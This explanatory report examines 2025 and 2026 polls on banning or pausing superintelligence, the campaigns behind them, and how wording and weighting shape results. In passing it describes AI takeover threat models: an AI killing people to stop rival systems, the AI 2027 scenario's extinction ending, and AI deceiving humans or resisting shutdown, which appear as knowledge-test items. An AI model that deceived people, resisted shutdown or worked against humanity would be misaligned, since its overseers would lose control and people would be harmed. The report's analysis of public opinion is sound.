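# Polling on banning superintelligence and on AI extinction risk in 2025

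## What did the polls ask about, and what were campaigners asking for in 2025?

In 2025 advocacy groups, commercial pollsters and research centres asked the public, mostly in the United States and Britain, two kinds of question about artificial intelligence (AI). Some asked whether governments should ban or delay superintelligence, AI that would outperform humans at nearly all mental tasks. Others asked whether people feared that AI could end humanity. Campaigners pressed politicians and journalists on both subjects during the same months. It is hard to tell from the polls alone whether the campaigns changed people's minds. Judging that also requires knowing what the campaigners wanted, how pollsters arrive at their figures, and what else people were reading about AI at the time.

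### Superintelligence and extinction risk

No company had built superintelligence in 2025, though several had announced it as their goal. Definitions vary in how far above people such a system must stand. The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the year's most prominent petition on the subject, describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, the institute's press release for the same petition, settled for AI that outperforms all humans at "most" such tasks. (The release went out in October 2025; the institute's website now shows a date in March 2026.)

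Superintelligence is also sometimes confused with artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, distinguishes it from AGI, which would match humans across all cognitive domains and would probably come first. Fortune (2026) used the two terms interchangeably in a report on British lawmakers. Most poll respondents have read none of these definitions, and someone who remembers a computer beating the world chess champion in 1997 could reasonably think that smarter-than-human AI arrived long ago.

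Extinction risk is the possibility that AI causes the death of all or nearly all humans. Scher and colleagues write that an AI might kill people on purpose, for instance to stop them from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival. They treat this as a much graver danger than wars, engineered diseases or economic upheaval, which humanity could probably survive. A poll question about "catastrophe" covers both kinds of danger, so its answers don't show what people think about extinction alone.

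### Four demands

Campaigners and pollsters used overlapping words for four proposals that would have very different effects.

Regulation lets companies keep building more powerful AI under rules, such as a licence requirement or a compulsory safety test before release. In its *Campaign Statement*, the British campaign group ControlAI asked lawmakers to back "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

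In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful AI models. None of the major companies complied, as O'Brien (2025) recalls in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, and Elon Musk, the letter's best-known signatory, was quietly founding his own AI company at the time.

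A conditional prohibition has no end date. It stays in force until somebody shows that certain conditions hold, which might take two years or never happen. The institute's 2025 Statement proposes one. Its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". The second condition gives polls an odd role, since public opinion would help to decide when the prohibition ends.

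A permanent ban has no conditions for lifting it. Hardly any of the year's main campaigners explicitly asked for one, although a respondent who hears "ban" without any qualification may well assume it is permanent.

The blurring of these demands began with the news coverage. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI labs*, called the Statement's demand a halt, a ban and a moratorium. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. ControlAI's campaign was also inconsistent. The lawmakers who support it signed up to regulation, while its website calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence and gives no condition for lifting the prohibition. Its head, Andrea Miotti, did give a condition in February 2025,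 saying that nobody should pursue such systems "until we know how to prove that they're safe".

People who agree on the Statement's wording can still disagree about what it would stop. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, propose one way to carry it out, through a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training an AI system with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs) and require official approval and monitoring from 10²² upwards. It would also ban some research on algorithms and prohibit keeping more than 16 high-end AI chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. By their figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in public use, took about four times the training limit. They accept that the halt might last decades.

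*New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, a commentary on the petition, interprets the same sentence far more loosely, to mean that nobody should do something with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence under present conditions. On this reading, signatories need not have any particular short-term policy in mind. So two people could both endorse the Statement but disagree about whether the law it calls for would stop next year's models.

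### How a poll works

Pollsters estimate what all the adults in a country think by asking a sample of perhaps two thousand. The sample never matches the country exactly, so pollsters weight the answers. If graduates make up 35% of adults but 50% of the sample, each graduate is counted as 0.7 of a person and everyone else as 1.3, which corrects the proportions. This works only if the non-graduates who answered think like the non-graduates who didn't. Weighting by age or education can't fix a sample that has too many technology enthusiasts of every age and education level.

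The margin of error is how far chance alone could move a poll's figure. For a random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give some answer, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It is largest when opinion splits evenly, at 3.1 percentage points either way for a thousand people and 2.2 for two thousand. Weighting some respondents more than others increases it a little. A change between two polls is less certain than either poll's result, because chance affects both. If each poll had a thousand people, support would have to rise by more than about 4.4 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

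That arithmetic assumes that the pollster chose people at random, and many pollsters do not. Some draw a sample from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys, often for small rewards, and then weight the results. YouGov, a British firm, works this way. The formula would give a margin of 2.0 points for its survey of 2,344 British adults for ControlAI on 16 and 17 January 2025, but only if YouGov had chosen them at random from all British adults. A probability-based panel comes closer to random selection. Its managers invite people at randomly chosen postal addresses, accept no volunteers, and typically lend equipment to those without internet access. This method costs much more, and many people still refuse to take part.

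A poll's margin of error doesn't include the effect of question wording. To measure that effect, researchers run a split-sample experiment, giving different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups. Half the respondents might see "prohibit superintelligence" and the other half "prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe". Because the groups are random, any difference in their answers larger than chance would produce must come from the extra words. The same method can reveal acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement presented. Researchers ask one group to support or oppose a single proposal and give the other a forced choice between stated alternatives.

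### The year's campaigns

ControlAI started first, with private briefings of British lawmakers. Its website dates the earliest to November 2024, but ControlAI (2026), its own account of the year, dates them to December. The group launched publicly on 6 February 2025, days before world leaders and technology executives met in Paris to discuss AI. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) reported that 16 lawmakers from both major parties had signed the group's statement. In March ControlAI began its Direct Institutional Plan, a plan to brief every relevant politician, official and journalist in turn and ask each to take a public position.

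More than 100 parliamentarians had joined by 9 December, according to TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025). Of the 125 who had signed by May 2026, 32 belonged to the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures, by lgonza's count in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. That assessment is friendly to ControlAI, and its authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has since brought a ControlAI draft bill against superintelligence into parliament, though Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* warns that bills of this type very rarely become law.

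This campaign was aimed mainly at politicians, with a smaller effort to reach the public. ControlAI counts 14 videos made with online creators and a little over 30,000 people in Britain and the United States who used its tools to contact their representatives. That is fewer than one in ten thousand people in the two countries. The creators had more than 20 million subscribers between them, but subscriber counts don't measure how many people watched the videos.

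On 3 April the AI Futures Project, a new American nonprofit, published *AI 2027*, a scenario that runs roughly month by month from mid-2025 to the arrival of superhuman AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, according to the nonprofit's *About Us* page, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. In one of its two endings, the leading developers slow down; in the other, they race and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. The writers presented the scenario as a forecast and said they were not making recommendations. It could have frightened readers but gave them no policy to support, so it counts as advocacy only loosely.

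*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), published on 16 September in the United States and two days later in Britain, gave a far more explicit warning. Yudkowsky and Soares, who both work at MIRI, argue that a sufficiently capable AI would develop its own goals, come into conflict with humanity and win easily. They call for an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence. Their claim covers AI built with anything like current techniques and understanding, so it leaves room, in principle, for building superintelligence one day by other means. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller. Of the year's four efforts, it was the one aimed most openly at the general public. In *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025), MIRI named getting everyone talking, not only policymakers and technical people, as one of its main goals.

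The Future of Life Institute released its Statement on 22 October, together with a national poll. The unusual mixture of signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured researchers in AI, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the British businessman Richard Branson. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, both from the American right, also signed, as did Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. O'Brien read the choice of Bannon and Beck as an attempt to reach President Trump's supporters while the president's staff were trying to loosen limits on AI.

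More than 700 people had signed the petition at launch, according to Daily Sabah's *Prince Harry, Meghan join hundreds urging AI superintelligence ban*. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, soon reported over 50,000 signatures, and the petition's website has since shown 71,390. These counts show how far the petition has spread among people willing to sign it, but they cannot replace a poll because signers choose to take part. The center also reported the main objection at the time, which was that the signatories had not explained how anyone would carry out a ban. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, was among the critics who raised it, and Scott Alexander answered that public agreement on the aim could push people to work out the details.

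### What else was in the news

People were also hearing about many other AI topics, most of them closer to daily life than superintelligence. The table lists the campaigns alongside some of the year's larger AI stories.

| Date in 2025 | Campaigns | Other AI news |
|---|---|---|
| 20–27 January | | The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model; American technology shares tumble a week later. OpenAI and partners announce Stargate, a plan for up to $500 billion of data centres |
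| 6 February | ControlAI goes public in Britain | Leaders gather in Paris the following week |
| 3 April | *AI 2027* appears | |
| 19 May | | President Trump signs the Take It Down Act, which covers sexual deepfakes |
| 28 May | | Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warns that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years |
| 1 July | | The Senate votes 99–1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill |
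| 7 August | | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| 26 August | | The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sue OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT |
| 16 September | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes on sale | Bereaved parents testify about chatbots before a Senate subcommittee |
| 30 September | | OpenAI launches Sora, an app for AI-generated video |
| 22 October | The Future of Life Institute releases its Statement | |
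| 28 October | | Amazon announces about 14,000 corporate job cuts |
| 4 November | | Voters in Virginia and New Jersey elect governors after campaigns in which electricity bills, and the part data centres play in them, were an issue |
| 11 December | | Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws |

The Senate vote and the December order were part of a fight over pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state law. Supporters wanted a single national standard, while opponents, including many Republican governors and state attorneys general, feared that the federal government would cancel the states' rules without replacing them. The fight brought AI regulation into ordinary political news for months, mostly without mention of superintelligence.

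Fears about jobs did not depend on what AI could already do. In October the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI reported that the best system they had tested could fully automate only 2.5% of a set of real computer-based work projects. Six days after the Statement came out, Amazon announced its job cuts, and in a memo to staff the company gave AI as a reason to run a leaner organisation.

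General unease about AI includes worries about lost jobs, faked videos and children's dependence on chatbots, as well as distrust of the companies. People can feel this unease without ever having heard of superintelligence, and it could easily lead them to tell a pollster that the government should ban it. The timing makes this unease hard to separate from the campaigns. On the day Yudkowsky and Soares's book reached American shops, the parents at the Senate hearing were describing deaths that had already happened.

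## How many people supported banning or delaying superintelligence?

In each of the 2025 polls on this question, between 60% and 67% of respondents wanted to stop the development of superintelligence, at least for a while. Some wanted a permanent ban, some wanted to wait until the technology is safe, and others wanted a pause until new laws are in place. When one pollster separated supporters of a permanent ban from the rest, only 30% of Americans said that nobody should ever develop such AI.

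### Never, or not yet

The 30% comes from the poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its Statement in October. The full report is *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the pollster Bryson Gillette, an American public-affairs consultancy. The firm surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October, recruiting them through text messages and a panel. It weighted the answers to match the national population and reported a margin of error of 2.2 points. The interviews began 13 days after Yudkowsky and Soares's book went on sale and ended 17 days before the Statement appeared, so the Statement can't have influenced the answers.

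Most people have no settled idea of what superhuman AI is, so the pollster described it as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", with examples such as outmanoeuvring human organisations and designing still better AI. The pollster also told respondents that Meta and OpenAI intend to build superhuman AI, and that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI (AI that matches skilled human experts) within months or even weeks. The description ended with the controversy over superhuman AI, in which proponents promise enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. Respondents also rated six benefits and six risks, including human extinction, as reasons for or against going ahead. This gave them more information than the word "superintelligence" alone, but an introduction like this can also influence people's answers.

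The pollster then sorted respondents by whether and how they thought companies should proceed. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gives the split between "never" and "not until it is safe" for superhuman AI. Transformer discloses that the Future of Life Institute is a donor to its publisher. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a summary for its website, gives the same split for expert-level AI. The figures marked "about" in the table come from subtraction.

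| Respondent's view | Superhuman AI | Expert-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% | 17% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 34% | 40% |
| "Ambiguous", in the pollster's classification | 16% | 22% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | about 11% | about 12% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |
| Remainder | about 4% | about 4% |

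The first two rows add up to the 64% reported in headlines. Adding them is fair when the question is whether development should go ahead now, because people who say "never" also don't want it now. But the two groups would disagree if someone showed that superintelligence was safe. In the institute's press release, Hardin attributes to the whole 64% the view that development should wait for "scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable", but nearly half of those people had said they never wanted it.

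The phrase "scientific agreement" is also closer to the Statement than to the poll. Bryson Gillette's report describes the middle position as development only after confirming that the technology can be controlled and made safe. It doesn't specify who must confirm this, so a company could claim to have done it. In a separate question about who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents chose international scientific organisations most often, with government regulators close behind. By the Future of Life Institute's count, about half of adults favoured some kind of scientific organisation. The press release therefore probably describes what many of the 64% would have wanted, but it doesn't accurately describe the question they answered.

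The poll's positions don't match the Statement exactly. The 34% accept something like its first condition for lifting the prohibition, scientific consensus. The 30% want more than the Statement proposes, and would presumably vote for it as the best available option. None of the positions mentions a law or the second condition, public buy-in. Someone can think that companies shouldn't build superintelligence without wanting the government to forbid it, but the poll's other results suggest that few Americans would make that distinction, since 73% supported heavy regulation and only 12% opposed it.

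Many of the people who chose "never" or "not until it is safe" seem to have considered the benefits they would be giving up. In the same survey, 67% of respondents thought that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, while 64% chose one of those two answers. These groups add up to 131%, so at least 31% of the sample must be in both.

Expert-level AI produced a less expected result. The Statement leaves it alone, yet 57% of respondents wanted no expert-level AI either, or none until it is proven safe. Moving from expert-level to superhuman AI raises the total by only 7 points, but it nearly doubles the share who say "never", from 17% to 30%. The distinction that campaigners draw between the two kinds of AI seems to matter to the public mainly as a reason for making a halt permanent. Some respondents may also have wanted to stop expert-level AI because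 the survey had just told them how quickly the next step could follow. (Bryson Gillette's summary puts the share who accept expert-level development at "just under 1-in-10". Its detailed results have 17%, and the detailed results are the ones to use.)

### Who wanted to stop it

People who wanted no superhuman AI, or none yet, were somewhat older and more often female than the country as a whole, but they were politically typical, which fits the political mix of the petition's signatories. The 16% who accepted development under current conditions were less typical of the country. Two-thirds were men, 47% were Republicans, and 22% worked in technology.

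Bryson Gillette also reports that people who know more about AI want more caution. The firm scored respondents on 16 questions about what AI can already do. Among the 24% with high scores, 72% wanted no superhuman AI ever, or none until it is safe. The figure was 64% in the middle group and 49% among the 15% with low scores.

This result is weaker evidence for the campaigners than it seems, because the test favours them. It included questions on whether AI can deceive humans and whether it can act to prevent people from shutting it down, and the pollster counted "already can" as the right answer to both. People who believe that AI already lies and resists being switched off will be warier of a more powerful version, so the score partly measures worry. People who described themselves as having advanced or expert knowledge leaned the other way, and they made up 36% of those who accepted superhuman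 AI under current conditions. But self-description is also a poor measure of knowledge, so it isn't clear from this poll whether learning more about AI makes people want to stop it.

Two-thirds of respondents (67%) thought that somebody would develop superhuman AI, and only 23% thought that technical limits or the government would prevent it. By the same overlap arithmetic as before, at least 31% of the sample must have opposed building it now but expected somebody to develop it anyway.

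### The claim about 95% of Americans

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, took a much higher figure from the same poll, saying in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He counted everyone except the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible".

His 95% includes the 64% who said "never" or "not until it is safe", the 16% whose position the pollster called ambiguous, about 11% who were content with normal business processes, and about 4% who fit none of these. The 11% accepted superhuman AI as long as it wasn't rushed. Roughly a third of the people in the 95% had not asked for development to stop.

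The institute's figure is true but misleading, because it treats not choosing an option as rejecting it, and the undecided haven't rejected anything. A race does mean going as fast as possible, which only 5% of people asked for, and someone who prefers normal business processes may well dislike a race. But the same method would produce an equally misleading figure against a ban. Since 30% chose "never", one could say that 70% of Americans don't want a permanent ban on superintelligence.

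Gallup counted responses in the more usual way in a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank concerned with technological rivalry between countries. It asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly, or put speed first even if that meant fewer rules. Of those surveyed, 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed, and 11% were unsure. Gallup reported the 80% who chose the rules. It could have used Tegmark's method, adding those who were unsure, and reported that 91% of Americans reject speed at the expense of safety.

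Tegmark is right that hardly anybody wants maximum speed. Gallup found 9% support for it when the alternative was slower progress under safety rules, and Bryson Gillette found 5% when respondents had more positions to choose from. The institute's press release and website summary both describe that 5% as the people who support the status quo of unregulated development, which is harder to defend. The pollster counts people who chose either normal business processes or maximum speed as accepting development under current conditions. For superhuman AI, they total 16%, which is still a small minority but about three times as large.

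### Support for a pause

Bryson Gillette's poll also found that 64% of respondents supported an immediate pause on advanced AI in general until the technology is proven safe. Respondents rated this and several other approaches one at a time, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose". Those who supported the pause may not be the same people as the 64% in the earlier question.

Because respondents rated each proposal separately, they could support incompatible ones. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support, and at least 37% of the sample must have supported both that and an immediate pause. Development can't be slow and halted at once, but a respondent could have wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards. The answers of people who scored low on the knowledge test are harder to explain. The pause was their second most popular approach, yet 39% of them supported unrestricted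 development, even though only 23% accepted superhuman AI under current conditions. Some of them probably agreed with whatever proposal they were shown. Among all adults, regulating AI like software and regulating it like pharmaceuticals were both more popular than the pause.

These results make the 64% for a pause weaker evidence than the 64% for "never" or "not until it is safe" in the earlier question, where each person ended up in a single category and couldn't support everything.

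Two months before that poll, an American survey company had asked about a pause on its own account. The results are in Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*. Between 30 July and 4 August 2025 it asked 1,509 US adults about "a temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks". The pause would last "until stronger regulations are in place", and the question introduced it as something that "some experts" had proposed. The full results were:

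- strongly in favour, 36.1%;
- somewhat in favour, 30.6%;
- not sure, 16.9%;
- somewhat against, 11.3%;
- strongly against, 5.0%.

In total, 67% were in favour and 16% against. Strong supporters outnumbered strong opponents by about seven to one. The fieldwork took place before Yudkowsky and Soares's book and the Statement came out, so neither created this majority.

Verasight asked about a weaker measure than the institute did. Its pause is explicitly temporary and would end once regulation was stronger, without proof that anything is safe. A legislature could meet that condition in a year with a fairly modest law. A supporter of ordinary regulation could say yes, and so could someone who wants superintelligence never to exist and sees a pause as a start. The 67% therefore includes people with very different aims, and the poll doesn't show how many of them would keep the pause going after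 new rules had passed.

The headline on the results is also broader than the question. It refers to a pause on "more powerful AI systems", which would naturally include next year's chatbots. The question was about systems that outperform humans at most tasks, and many respondents would not put next year's chatbots in that class.

### A ban among milder rules

YouGov's January survey for ControlAI was the year's first on the subject and the only one of these conducted in Britain. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 60% of 2,344 UK adults supported prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans. The group's summary lists only the share in favour of each measure. It omits the questions and the numbers of people opposed and undecided, so the other 40% could be mostly opposed or mostly unsure.

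The summary does show how a ban compares with other rules, because YouGov asked about a long list of them:

| Measure | Support among UK adults |
|---|---|
| A safety regime for AI development | 87% |
| Compulsory testing of advanced models by the AI Safety Institute | 82% |
| Legal liability for companies whose AI causes harm | 82% |
| Monitoring of large computing clusters | 76% |
| Prohibiting AI that could break out of its environment | 75% |
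| Making the AI Safety Institute a regulator | 74% |
| Halting the quick development of superintelligence | 73% |
| Licensing | 71% |
| Prohibiting AI that could repeatedly improve itself | 63% |
| Prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans | 60% |

The AI Safety Institute is a government body that tests companies' models but could not compel them to change anything. The ban that matters most to ControlAI, on smarter-than-human AI, had the least support, though six in ten people backed it. The same respondents answered all ten questions, so at least 13% of them wanted to halt the "quick" development of superintelligence but didn't support banning smarter-than-human AI. They may want companies to go more slowly.

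Perrigo describes the 87% as support for a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release, which is not a ban on building superintelligence. Under such a law, a company could still train a superintelligent system and run it internally for years without releasing it. That is the situation that worries campaigners who fear losing control of such a system.

Prohibiting superintelligence and requiring proof of safety before release could have similar effects in practice. If nobody knows how to prove that a superintelligent system is safe, requiring proof amounts to a ban on release. At least 27% of respondents supported requiring proof but did not support the prohibition. Some of them presumably assume that a competent company could supply the proof, while others may prefer rules to bans. Which explanation is right would matter to a campaigner choosing between the two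 measures, but it can't be determined from the published percentages.

TIME gave Perrigo's report two titles. The one on the page was about the British public wanting stricter rules than its government does, and the one for links and search results was about Britons wanting to ban smarter-than-human AI. The poll supports both, but the ban was the least popular item on the list.

### The same majority in 2023

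The Future of Life Institute said that, to its knowledge, its poll was the first public large-scale survey of American attitudes to developing superintelligence and AGI. Verasight had finished collecting responses for its survey two months earlier. At least two other surveys had asked Americans about stopping smarter-than-human AI in 2023, and both found 63% in favour. Those two surveyed only about 1,100 people each, so the institute's claim may still be correct if "large-scale" means two thousand people.

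The date of one of the two figures has caused some confusion. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* describes a YouGov survey of 1,118 voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for tighter controls on AI. The article dates the survey to "last September", which anyone reading it in early 2025 would take to mean September 2024.

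The 63% figure was well over a year old. AIPI's press release *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* describes a survey conducted from 2 to 6 September 2023. The release focuses on liability and political advertising and doesn't mention the 63%, but the pollster, month and sample size all match, which is good evidence that the figure came from the same survey. PC Gamer had also taken the story from Vox, and Mind Matters' *New Poll Says Most People Don’t Want “Super AI”* discussed a Vox article on such a poll in October 2023. The figure belongs with the 2023 baseline and doesn't measure opinion in 2025.

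According to PC Gamer, 63% of voters agreed that regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence, 16% disagreed and 21% didn't know. It is unclear which policy they agreed to, because the article describes it in two other ways. It quotes the question as being about whether regulation should have the goal of "delaying" superintelligence, while its headline refers to preventing it "from ever being achieved". The latter is a permanent ban, which 30% chose when Bryson Gillette offered it as a separate position.

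The other 63% figure comes from the Sentience Institute, an American nonprofit that studies attitudes to animals and artificial minds. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) report that just under 63% of US adults in its AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI. They drew the 1,099 respondents from several commercial panels between May and July 2023, excluded anyone who had taken part in an earlier round or failed an attention check, and weighted the results to census figures.

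In AIMS, 64% of respondents also supported banning data centres able to train such a system. Support for this means of enforcement was no lower than for the ban itself, although people often like an aim more than the means of achieving it. This is relevant to the main criticism of the 2025 Statement, that its signatories had not explained how anyone would carry it out. The limits on computing power that Scher and colleagues propose may be no less popular than the ban. ControlAI's finding that 76% supported monitoring large computing clusters also suggests this. As far as the published results show, neither survey's questions included the drawbacks, and support might be quite different for a treaty that confiscated chips or held back useful medical AI.

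In AIMS, 69% of respondents supported a ban on sentient AI, meaning AI that can have positive and negative experiences such as happiness and suffering. Fewer supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI. A machine that suffers isn't obviously dangerous. Some supporters may have wanted to spare such machines from existing, and others may find the idea of an artificial mind disturbing. A good part of the public will therefore support banning a kind of AI for reasons unrelated to losing control of it. One can't assume that these people have accepted the campaigners' argument when they also support a ban on superintelligence.

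AIMS gave respondents much less preparation than the institute's poll did. Anthis and colleagues deliberately kept explanation to a minimum, showing respondents only short definitions of robots and AIs in general and of large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT. They included no list of extreme risks to rate. The figure in the institute's poll, which had a much longer introduction, was 64%. The introduction may still have made a difference, because the two surveys were more than two years apart and asked different things, and a change in opinion could have masked its effect. Only a split-sample experiment could separate the effect of the introduction from a change in opinion.

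### The results together

The next table sets the main results side by side, with the 2023 surveys at the bottom for comparison.

| Survey | Field dates | Sample | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, by YouGov (ControlAI) | 16–17 January 2025 | 2,344 UK adults | Prohibit AI that could become smarter than humans | 60% support |
| The same | The same | The same | Require proof of safety before release | 87% support |
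| Verasight, for itself | 30 July–4 August 2025 | 1,509 US adults | Temporary pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations exist | 67% in favour, 16% against, 17% not sure |
| Future of Life Institute, by Bryson Gillette | 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Superhuman AI: never, or not until safe | 30% never, 34% not until safe, 16% ambiguous, 16% accept development |
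| The same | The same | The same | Expert-level AI: never, or not until safe | 17% never, 40% not until safe, 22% ambiguous, 17% accept development |
| The same | The same | The same | Immediate pause on advanced AI until proven safe | 64% support |
| AIPI, by YouGov (PC Gamer) | 2–6 September 2023 | 1,118 US voters | Regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence | 63% agree, 16% disagree, 21% don't know |
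| Sentience Institute, AIMS (Anthis and colleagues) | May–July 2023 | 1,099 US adults | Ban smarter-than-human AI | 63% support |

AIPI, Verasight and Bryson Gillette each found 16% on the opposing side, even though they used different questions and samples. The match must be partly coincidence, because disagreeing with a goal for regulation, opposing a temporary pause and accepting superhuman AI under current conditions are different opinions. Still, the three surveys, conducted across two years, suggest that roughly one American in six is willing to support continued development. The remaining non-supporters, about a fifth of each sample, took no clear side.

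Those undecided people could not overturn the majority. Even if all of them in Verasight's sample had opposed the pause, supporters would still have outnumbered opponents by two to one. The same is true of ControlAI's poll, where opponents and undecided people, whose shares are missing, can total at most 40%. A permanent ban had much weaker support. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 30% supported one, and adding everyone whose answer was ambiguous or unclassified would raise that only to about half.

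Sampling error is also too small to put the broader majority in doubt, although the published margins aren't comparable. Verasight reports a margin of 3.1 points for 1,509 people. The standard formula gives 2.5 points for a random sample of that size and 3.1 for one of about 1,000, so weighting has apparently reduced Verasight's effective sample by a third. Bryson Gillette's margin of 2.2 points is the formula's result for 2,000 people, with no allowance for weighting. If its weights were as uneven as Verasight's, its margin would be about 2.7 points. Support of 64% would be well above half with a margin of either 2.2 or 2.7 points.

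## How much does support for a ban depend on the question?

How a pollster asks about a ban can change the result much more than sampling error can. In June 2026, one survey of American voters found 82%, 63% and 21% support for holding back more powerful AI, depending on the question. The same people answered all three questions in one sitting, so a change in opinion can't explain the gaps.

### One sample, three answers

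The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank whose 2023 survey found that 63% of voters favoured preventing superintelligence, questioned 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June 2026. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) lists every question with its results, so the wordings are easy to compare.

In one question, 82% of respondents agreed that companies "should not" build AI that is "smarter than humans" until they "can demonstrate" that it would stay under their control. The other options were to disagree or say they were not sure.

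Later in the questionnaire AIPI described three approaches to regulation, two at a time, and asked people which of the two they preferred.

- Under "no regulation", companies face no extra rules, and anyone who uses AI to break the law bears all the responsibility.
- Under "regulatory guardrails", the law makes companies apply safety and security standards to their most advanced models. The models must have protections against extreme risks, which include AI "evading human control" and helping people to make biological weapons.
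- Under the "ban", it is illegal "for the time being" to build AI "more powerful than those currently in existence". Companies may build such systems only once further research has proved that they would be safe.

| What respondents were choosing between | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree: no smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | 82% agree, 8% disagree | 10% |
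| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation | 19% |
| Temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21% ban, 66% standards | 13% |
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% standards, 8% no regulation | 14% |

Support for the ban fell by 42 points when the alternative changed from no regulation to mandatory standards, although AIPI described the ban in almost the same words both times. Apparently every respondent saw all three pairs, because the toplines mark questions that only some respondents answered, and these have no such mark. If so, at least 42% of the sample chose the ban in one pairing but not in the other.

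### Why each format gives its number

The statement that got 82% is awkward to disagree with, because doing so seems to mean saying that companies should build AI smarter than humans before they can control it. The statement mentions no law or cost, and "should not" could express a hope about how companies will behave, so even someone who opposes all regulation could agree. In the toplines, it also comes right after a statement that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI, which 84% agreed with.

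The ban goes much further. It would be a law against every system more powerful than today's, so it would stop next year's chatbots as well as superintelligence. Still, 63% chose it, in large part because the only other choice was to leave companies without any new rules. People who wanted something in between had to pick one of the extremes or say they were not sure.

A simple model shows how the same opinions can produce both 63% and 21% support for a ban. Suppose each person has a preferred level of strictness from 0 to 10 and picks whichever option is closer to it. Put no regulation at 0, mandatory standards at 5 and the ban at 10. Someone at 6 will choose the ban over no regulation, because 6 is nearer to 10 than to 0, but will choose standards over the ban. Everyone above 5 prefers the ban to no regulation, but only those above 7.5 prefer it to standards. In this model, the 42-point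 gap is mostly people between 5 and 7.5, who want firm rules and would accept a ban if the only alternative were no regulation.

The answers to the three pairings are consistent and give a clear order, with standards first, a ban second and no regulation a distant third. Voters prefer a ban to no regulation by nearly four to one, but they prefer standards to a ban by three to one. A campaigner could truthfully cite the first result as support for a ban and a company could cite the second as opposition, so neither figure means much without the alternative voters were offered.

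AIPI asked the same kind of question about local data centres. 57% of voters chose to keep new data centres out of their community when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but only 38% did when the alternative was data centres whose AI systems had to meet safety rules. The ban on data centres kept two-thirds of its support against a regulated alternative, while the ban on more powerful AI kept only one-third. This may be because people object to data centres for local reasons, such as electricity bills, that AI safety rules don't address. If so, the ban on more powerful AI lost more of its support because the safety standards seemed to address its supporters' worries.

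### The sponsor's preferred answer

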